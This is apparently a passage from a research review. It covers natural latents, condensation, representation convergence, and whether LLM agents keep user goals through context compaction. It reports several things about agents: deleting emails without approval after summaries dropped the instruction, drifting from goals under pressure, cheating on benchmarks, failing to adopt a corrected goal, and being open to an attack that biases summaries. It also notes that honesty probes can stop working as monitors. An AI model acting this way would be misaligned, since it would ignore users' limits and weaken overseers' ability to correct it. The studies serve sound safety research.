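- **redundancy**: *X*₁ alone determines the variable, and so does *X*₂ alone.

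The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Any patch with enough molecules gives almost the same temperature, so an observer can recover it even if most of the patches are missing. Once the observer knows the temperature, they learn almost nothing more about the exact motions in one patch by measuring those in a distant patch.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂ but explain them with different latent variables, *A* and *B* respectively. Bob's variable must satisfy mediation, which means it accounts for everything that links *X*₁ and *X*₂, but it is otherwise unrestricted. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if *A* is natural, then *B* determines *A*.

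The reason is easiest to see with two parts. By redundancy, Alice can work out *A* from either *X*₁ or *X*₂, and the two answers always agree. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once the value of *B* is fixed, so the two answers are independent too. Independent answers can always agree only if that value of *B* leaves just one possible answer. If *A* could still be "hot" or "cold" with equal probability, the answers would disagree half the time.

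Alice can get this guarantee only if her variable is natural. Bob may use *X*₁ as his latent variable, because once *X*₁ is known, *X*₂ adds no information about it. If every permitted choice of *B* determines *A*, then *X*₁ must determine *A*. The same argument applies to *X*₂. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

Real systems meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Let ε_med be the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ still share given *B*, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about *A* that remains after seeing either part alone. Then the uncertainty about *A* given *B* is at most

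ε_med + 2ε_red.

To see why, suppose Bob knows *B* and then sees *X*₁. His remaining uncertainty about *A* is at most ε_red. But he can't have learned much about *A* from *X*₁ that he didn't already know from *B*. *X*₂ reveals the same things about *A* as *X*₁, to within another ε_red, and given *B* the two parts share at most ε_med of information. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* explains more simply that a variable that satisfies mediation contains essentially all the information the parts have in common.

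### Which facts about a coin survive?

Suppose a bag contains two kinds of coin, one landing heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. Someone draws a coin and flips it 200 times. The first hundred flips almost always reveal which kind it is, and so do the second hundred. Once the kind is known, the flips are independent of each other. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent with a very small error, and any other set of concepts that explains the link between the two halves must also determine the kind of coin.

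Wentworth and Lorell calculate a less tidy case, in which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely and Carol flips the coin in two batches of 1,000. They ask which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer unless the coin is close to fair, and on average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so ε_med is 0. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side, and the true figure is about 0.04.

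The more common side isn't a natural latent, because it leaves too much unexplained. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will have about 900 too, but someone told only that heads were more common couldn't predict this. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the more common side accounts for at most one bit. A more precise record of the bias would account for more, but it would be harder to recover from one batch.

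| What the observer records | Uncertainty after one batch | Shared information left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the bias is above ½ | 0.04 bits | at least 2.9 bits |
| The bias to the nearest tenth | 0.33 bits | at least 0.7 bits |
| The bias to the nearest hundredth | about 2.3 bits | almost none |

No amount of rounding makes both errors small. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work allowed "stochastic" natural latents such as the exact bias, which either batch can estimate but not determine. In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they explain that they later found the resulting guarantees much less satisfying. They also conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable error exists too. According to a note on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, their first proof contained an invalid step, and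 they found a new proof a year later.

The parity of the total number of heads (whether it is even or odd) fails both conditions completely. Seeing one batch leaves the chance of an even total at almost exactly fifty-fifty, and even 1,999 of the 2,000 flips don't determine the parity. It therefore also fails a weaker form of redundancy, in which the remaining parts must determine the variable whichever one is left out. (*Minimal motivation of natural latents* shows that under this weaker form, Bob's variable is guaranteed to fix only the probabilities of Alice's.) Bob can predict the flips as well as anyone by tracking only the coin's bias, but the bias doesn't determine the parity. If Alice has bet on an even total, Bob can't share her goal without going back to the individual flips.

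### What the theorem leaves open

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions, and even a small disagreement can matter a lot. Wentworth and Lorell raise this objection themselves in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*. Suppose two machines each print a random 1,000-bit number. Alice is certain that the numbers are identical. Bob thinks they are unrelated, but allows a one in 2⁵⁰ chance that the machines always match. For Alice, the shared number is a natural latent of 1,000 bits. Bob sees almost nothing to explain, so he can do without a latent variable. Yet 50 bits of evidence would bring him most of the way to her view, and a single matching pair provides far more.

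This sensitivity may be appropriate, since one good experiment can change which concepts people need. But it means two agents who have seen slightly different evidence can't rely on the theorem to match their concepts.

They must also agree on some way to divide the system into parts. If Alice divides the air in one room into patches, the room's temperature is a natural latent. Suppose Bob instead treats each room as a single part, and the rooms have separate heaters, so their temperatures are unrelated. Nothing links his parts, so he needs no latent variable. The number of parts also matters. Wentworth and Lorell note that for 1,000 rolls of a biased die, treating every roll as a separate part gives a poor error bound, while treating the first 500 and last 500 rolls as two parts gives a much better one.

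The theorem doesn't show that people value natural latents. The grower's count of rooms above 90 degrees is fairly likely to survive a change of model. Each room's temperature is a natural latent over the patches of air in it, and the two temperatures determine the count. Another model that accounts for how the patches in each room vary together will therefore determine the count too, unless a room is very close to 90 degrees. The theorem doesn't help with a family's concept of their grandmother's original ring, because nothing else in the world distinguishes the ring from a perfect copy. It doesn't help with a completely hidden feeling for the same reason, though a feeling that also affects the person's voice, sleep and later choices is more likely to survive.

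Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that Bob's variables determine Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. A helper's model could contain everything needed to compute a person's goal concept, and the helper could still use the wrong variable.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is about how to organise the many concepts in a person's model, some of which are about one thing and some about thousands. Demski's review, *Condensation*, explains it using the example of an information desk where clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. It therefore helps to keep a separate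 notebook on differential equations, tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, instead of copying the same material into each subject's notebook.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words then takes one of two values from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Each word contains 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. If each word has its own notebook, answering a question about the first two words requires reading 4 bits, although the words together contain only 3, because both notebooks include the topic. Moving the topic to a notebook tagged for all three words reduces the reading to 3 bits. If that notebook is tagged for only the second and third words, the first word's notebook must still include the topic, and the question again requires reading 4 bits.

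Eisenstat proved that any two systems that reach the minimum cost for every set of questions must roughly correspond. For any group of questions, the notebooks tagged for every question in the group, and possibly others, contain the same information in both systems. An approximate version of the result covers systems close to the minimum. The result applies to concepts at many levels, whereas natural latents apply to a single shared variable.

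Demski points out that some data can't be organised this well, even approximately. The theory also measures only how much text the clerk fetches, not how hard that text is to use, which is a serious omission for bounded agents. It depends, too, on visitors asking several questions at once, an assumption that Demski finds hard to justify except by its results.

Like homogenization, the strongest form of agreement requires a gap between scales. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat gives the example of a tree much larger than one of its branches. An observer can work out the tree's overall shape without looking at the branch, which keeps the two concepts separate. A random walk has no such gap. If two people summarise it by recording its position at different sets of times, each position in one summary is roughly predictable from a few in the other, but the positions don't correspond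 one to one. Eisenstat expects similar difficulties for magnets near their critical temperature, where it is still unclear what the theory implies about two different renormalization schemes.

Kirchner also scored concepts taken from small language models. One method, a sparse autoencoder, finds features that are rarely active. Another, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which the model's internal activity varies most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the best possible saving. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did best on a task about which of 50 words had been repeated, because the autoencoder split that one concept into many. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner did not test the prediction that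 matters most here, that two good systems find the same concepts.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that neural networks trained on different data for different tasks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. A network turns each picture or text into a list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in space. Researchers compare a vision network with a language network by giving the first a set of pictures and the second the captions, then checking whether the two sets of points are arranged similarly.

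*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures exaggerate the similarity of large networks. Wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. The researchers compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. They then shuffled the captions, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

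This correction greatly weakened the evidence from centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure, the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, kept a correlation with capability near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

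*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The study found the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items in each network, then counted the links that two networks shared. After the same correction, all 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more.

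They then reduced the credit for a shared link if its relative length differed between the networks. The table shows how much of each score remained on average.

| Credit for a link whose length differs by 10% | Nearest-neighbour score | Connecting-links score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 91% | 86% | 83% |
| 39% | 39% | 35% |
| Less than 0.01% | 6% | 6% |

A stricter rule was bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more, which is more informative. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

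The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Average CKA similarity was 0.864 for untrained models with random settings, but only 0.612 for trained models. By this measure, training made the models less alike, and much of their similarity came from their shared design. This result does less to weaken the evidence about neighbours, because CKA is the measure that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable as evidence of convergence. Shared design also explains agreement between pictures and captions less well, since an untrained network has not learned that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" belong together.

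The same paper compares networks to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across species but whose brain systems for planning and decisions differ a great deal. If networks are like this, two of them could represent a scene similarly and still use different concepts to evaluate it.

Researchers also disagree about what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the agreement depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the models. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists two possible causes: training may favour simple representations, and fewer representations may work for many tasks than for one. Other researchers have translated between networks' representations without matched examples, using only how the points in each representation are arranged, and *Platonic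 Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) does the same with brain recordings. Such translation would help with the pointers problem, because a helper could look for a person's concepts without matched examples.

None of these studies tests mediation or redundancy, so they don't show that the shared structure consists of natural latents. Agreement about neighbours can also be too weak to transfer a goal from one network to another. Suppose two networks agree that the nearest neighbour of some remark is a known insult, but the distance between them is 1 in the first network and 3 in the second. A rule against anything within 2 of the insult would forbid the remark in the first network and allow it in the second.

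## Do today's AI systems keep their goals when their representations change?

AI agents built on language models now work on tasks that take hours, and they replace their own record of the task along the way. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the agent's instructions, reasoning and tool results fill the window, most systems ask a model to summarize this history, remove it from the window and continue from the summary. This step, called compaction, works as an aggregation map from histories to summaries.

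"Keeping a goal" through such a change can mean several things. Suppose a user tells an assistant not to delete any email without approval. Later, the instruction may or may not still be in the assistant's context, the assistant may or may not still obey it, and "approval" may have kept its original meaning or widened to include any message telling the assistant to carry on. Most experiments measure only the wording or the behaviour.

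### Instructions that summaries drop

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this case. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until they said so. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it and the agent received a scripted message to continue. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

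The summary kept the instruction in 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%). Losing the instruction therefore made deletions more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in 47 of the sessions where it was missing. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, using the same summaries and mailbox, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

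In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 such constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. The summaries kept 17% of them on average. Constraints on how the agent should reach an answer were kept least often.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues studied stronger models on longer tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). One task was to rebuild a command-line program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The request for a summary explicitly asked for lasting constraints, but on average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary builds on the one before, so an omitted rule rarely returns. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

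The task scores showed little sign of this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each scored about the same whether the system compacted their histories at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. An agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but the rules existed only in its context. The score measures how well the finished program works, so it can't detect a missing rule. But the lost rules don't explain when agents began to cheat, because they started before the first compaction.

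Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

The two studies' overall figures, 17% and 81%, measure different things. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models to write the summaries, and usually stated each constraint once, at the start of a very long history. Salle and colleagues counted every instruction, including the requirements that summaries seldom lose. But Wang and colleagues' use of artificial constraints can't explain the whole gap, because they also tested constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, and no method kept more than 29% of those.

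Wang and colleagues' remedy is to keep constraints in a list separate from the summary. A small model reads only the user's messages and copies any lasting constraint into the list, which the system attaches to each summary. The list kept more than 90% of the constraints in all three settings. On two-choice questions about what to do next, compliance rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. This is the kind of handover rule the grower needed, because it conserves a chosen quantity separately. Such protection may also matter for security, since *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that biases the summary to omit a legitimate constraint.

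### When the agent keeps its goal but loses its place

An agent can also fail when it still has its original instruction. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued with the summary and the original instruction. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by the best model, Claude Opus 5.

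Bad summaries may not have caused the whole drop. The researchers chose tasks that the agent had already solved, and allowed it no more steps than the successful run had taken. Even an agent with its full history might sometimes fail to finish within that limit.

When the interruption came three-quarters of the way through a task instead of a quarter, success rose from 64% to 86% in coding but fell from 53% to 35% in web searches. Finished code stays in the files, while search results exist only in the history. After a quarter of a coding task, agents with a summary did slightly worse (64.0%) than agents with the files and no record of the history (66.7%). Some summaries also presented a tentative finding as settled, which led the agent to stop too early.

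### Remembering what decisions depend on

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proposes that an agent's memory keep only the differences between histories that affect what the agent should do, rather than describe the past as an ordinary summary does. It applies rate-distortion theory to memory and defines distortion as the loss in decision quality. The agent has a fixed number of memory slots and must assign every possible history to one of them.

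For a given question, the loss from an action is the value of the best action minus the value of that one. The paper proves that a group of histories can share a slot with a loss of at most ε if and only if

some single action has a loss of at most ε for every history in the group.

In one hypothetical history, the user asked the assistant to wait for approval before deleting, so asking is worth 1 and deleting is worth 0. In another, the user has already approved the deletion, so deleting is worth 1 and asking again is worth 0.9. Asking loses at most 0.1, so an assistant that tolerates this loss can merge the two histories. If the user hated unnecessary questions and asking again were worth only 0.5, the assistant would need to distinguish between them.

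Even if every two histories in a slot can share a good action, there may be no good action for the whole group. For example, if three guests each have a different allergy and each of three dishes contains a different one of those allergens, any two guests can share a dish but no dish suits all three. Finding the best way to fill the slots is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The paper's method, DeMem, instead starts with a coarse grouping and refines it only when the evidence shows that two histories in a slot can't share a good action.

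On questions about long conversations, DeMem scored 91.1% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 88.8% for the best competing memory system and 68.1% for a model given the whole conversation. Its 2.3-point lead over the best competitor is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 4 points. The results support the idea behind the method more clearly, because how similar two pieces of history looked was very weakly correlated (0.10) with whether they held compatible evidence.

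The theory treats each question as a decision that doesn't affect later ones. In a longer task, merging situations just because the same action is good in both can ruin a plan, as it did for the traveller who merged two trains. DeMem also learns from rewards, so nothing trains it to remember a rule that doesn't affect the reward.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, studied tasks with many steps. They kept the agent fixed, using GPT-5.6 Luna, and searched for a short program φ that updates its memory:

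new state = φ(old state, last action, new observation).

A language model proposes programs, and the search tests each one by running the agent with it. A program qualifies if the agent keeps at least 90% of the success rate it has with its full history and the program needs less text than a simple starting program. When a program fails, the model compares the agent's runs with full-history runs to find what information the program lost, then revises it. In a simulated household, one program records the agent's location, the containers it has searched, what it is holding and whether it is still searching.

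The table gives the success rate and the average number of tokens the agent read per step.

| Task | Full history | Learned state | Ordinary summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object and place it | 100%, 281 | 96%, 82 | 94%, 211 |
| Heat an object and place it | 74%, 555 | 85%, 172 | 63%, 256 |
| Place two objects | 90%, 430 | 86%, 402 | 83%, 245 |
| Experiment with forces | 42%, 394 | 75%, 412 | 33%, 265 |

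The savings depend on the task, and the search found little or nothing to leave out for the last two. The differences in success are noisy, since the agent with its full history scored anywhere from 42% to 92% on the forces task in different runs. Averaged over three runs of the evaluation, success was 1.7 points higher with the learned states than with full histories (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 5.3).

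Unlike ordinary summaries, the learned programs need no further calls to a language model. But each program suits one family of tasks, and a new kind of goal would need a new search. The agent also received its instruction separately from the compressed state, so the experiment shows that a compact memory can help an agent pursue a goal but does not show that the goal itself would survive compression.

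### Checking a summary before relying on it

Both methods measure the loss in a chosen quantity (reward in one, task success in the other) and refine the memory in response, which is the basic idea of goal-oriented error control. But they need repeated trials, and an agent in the middle of a new task may have only one history and one summary.

In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) check each summary during the task. While a model writes the summary, the agent takes a few more steps using its full history. A language model acting as a judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps relied on and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the system repairs the summary. In one failure they describe, a user wanted a function removed from one file and kept in another, but the instruction in the summary was to remove it everywhere. An agent with the full history would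 leave the second file alone, so comparing its steps with the summary would reveal the mistake.

Slipstream raised success by up to 8.8 percentage points, taking a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from solving 22.0% of coding tasks to 30.8%. Writing summaries in parallel without checking them produced little or no gain, so the improvement came from the check.

The method resembles the trust-region check, in which an engineer runs the fine model at a few points, more than the residual method, because the judge gives the summary a mark out of ten and doesn't estimate the error in any particular quantity. If the agent's next few steps don't involve deleting anything, they may not refer to the rule against deletion, so a summary without the rule could pass. The coarse model of the two-room house similarly gave no weight to the room where the error was. Chen and colleagues found that at least 88% of the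 errors they observed first appeared within three steps, but a forgotten prohibition may not matter until much later.

None of these systems takes compliance with the user's constraints as its quantity of interest, estimates the error in that quantity and adds detail where the error is large. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes a step in that direction by training a second agent to detect and correct departures from the goal during a task, but the second agent supervises behaviour instead of choosing how much detail to remember.

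### Competing goals over a long task

An agent can also depart from a goal that is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then gave it emails and news reports that pressed it towards the other goal. The drift score measured how far the share of its budget invested in line with its original goal fell, compared with a run without this pressure. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, would give a score of 0.2.

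When simply told to maximise profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them to ignore the other aim reduced drift sharply. In the harder test, the models had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones. The models that drifted more also misstated their goal more often.

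To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift was usually much lower. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents were continuing the pattern in their context, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

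In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift under pressure alone. But several began to drift when they were given a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In the longest version with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old stocks.

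Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini followed its goal consistently once the instructions specified that existing holdings counted as part of the budget. Most models also recovered much better in a simulated emergency room than in the fund.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models would switch goals when the goal in their instructions was replaced partway through a run. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, which would be a problem for a designer who needs to correct an agent.

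*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a constraint stayed in the agent's instructions throughout twelve coding tasks, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. GPT-5 mini was breaking the constraint in every run by the ninth task when instructed to favour speed over an extra security check, but it drifted little when instructed to favour security. The agent seems to have drifted because of values from training, even though it could still read the instruction. The researchers used small codebases and forced a choice between two options, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work.

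More recent models hold on to the main goal well. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), agents built browser games over about a thousand model calls each, with several compactions. In the last quarter of large builds, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell to 91.4%, but its work still served the goal 100% of the time. Most of the unplanned work was on features approved after the agent wrote the plan. Kimi K3 scored 96.1% for keeping to the goal, or 99.3% excluding violations of rules about how to work. Such rules were also among the instructions that summaries lost most often.

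Evaluators can't always tell whether a change in a system's behavior is a fault. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no standard criterion for separating drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives.

### Does the concept behind the words stay the same?

An agent may have the right goal in its context but apply it to the wrong thing. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes this failure, in which the goal and its object are both present but the link between them has failed, from one in which the goal is missing from the context. For example, an agent might remember that it mustn't edit the payments file and have that file open, yet treat the rule as applying to a different file. Adding the rule to a list wouldn't repair the link, because the agent already remembers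 the rule.

The link could also change inside the model. To find a concept such as honesty there, researchers record the model's activations *h*, the numbers it computes while reading a text, and look for a direction *w* along which honest and dishonest statements differ. This direction gives them a probe, whose reading is *w*·*h*. The goal-drift experiments by Arike, Menon, Saebo and their colleagues measured what agents did and wrote, not their activations, so they don't show whether such a direction still separates honest from dishonest statements after fine-tuning (further training), late in a long conversation or in a successor model.

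A change in the probe's reading would not by itself show whether the model had lost the concept of honesty. Suppose honest statements produce activations of (1, 0) and dishonest ones (−1, 0), so that a probe with *w* = (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If fine-tuning moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe reads 0 for both, although the model distinguishes them as well as before. A new probe trained on labelled statements would find the difference again, but anyone relying on the old one could no longer monitor honesty.

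A steady reading can mislead too. If all the honest statements in a test are also polite, a direction that has come to track politeness instead of honesty will still pass. So the test should include rude honest statements and polite dishonest ones. Even then, a correct reading doesn't show that the model uses the concept when it acts. To check that, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

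If a successor model has a different number of activations, the old probe can't be applied to it. Researchers could run the same texts through both models and fit a map from the new activations to the old ones. Like de Blanc's method, this would return a best match even if the new model had no concept of honesty, so they would still need labelled examples to check that the translated probe tracks honesty.
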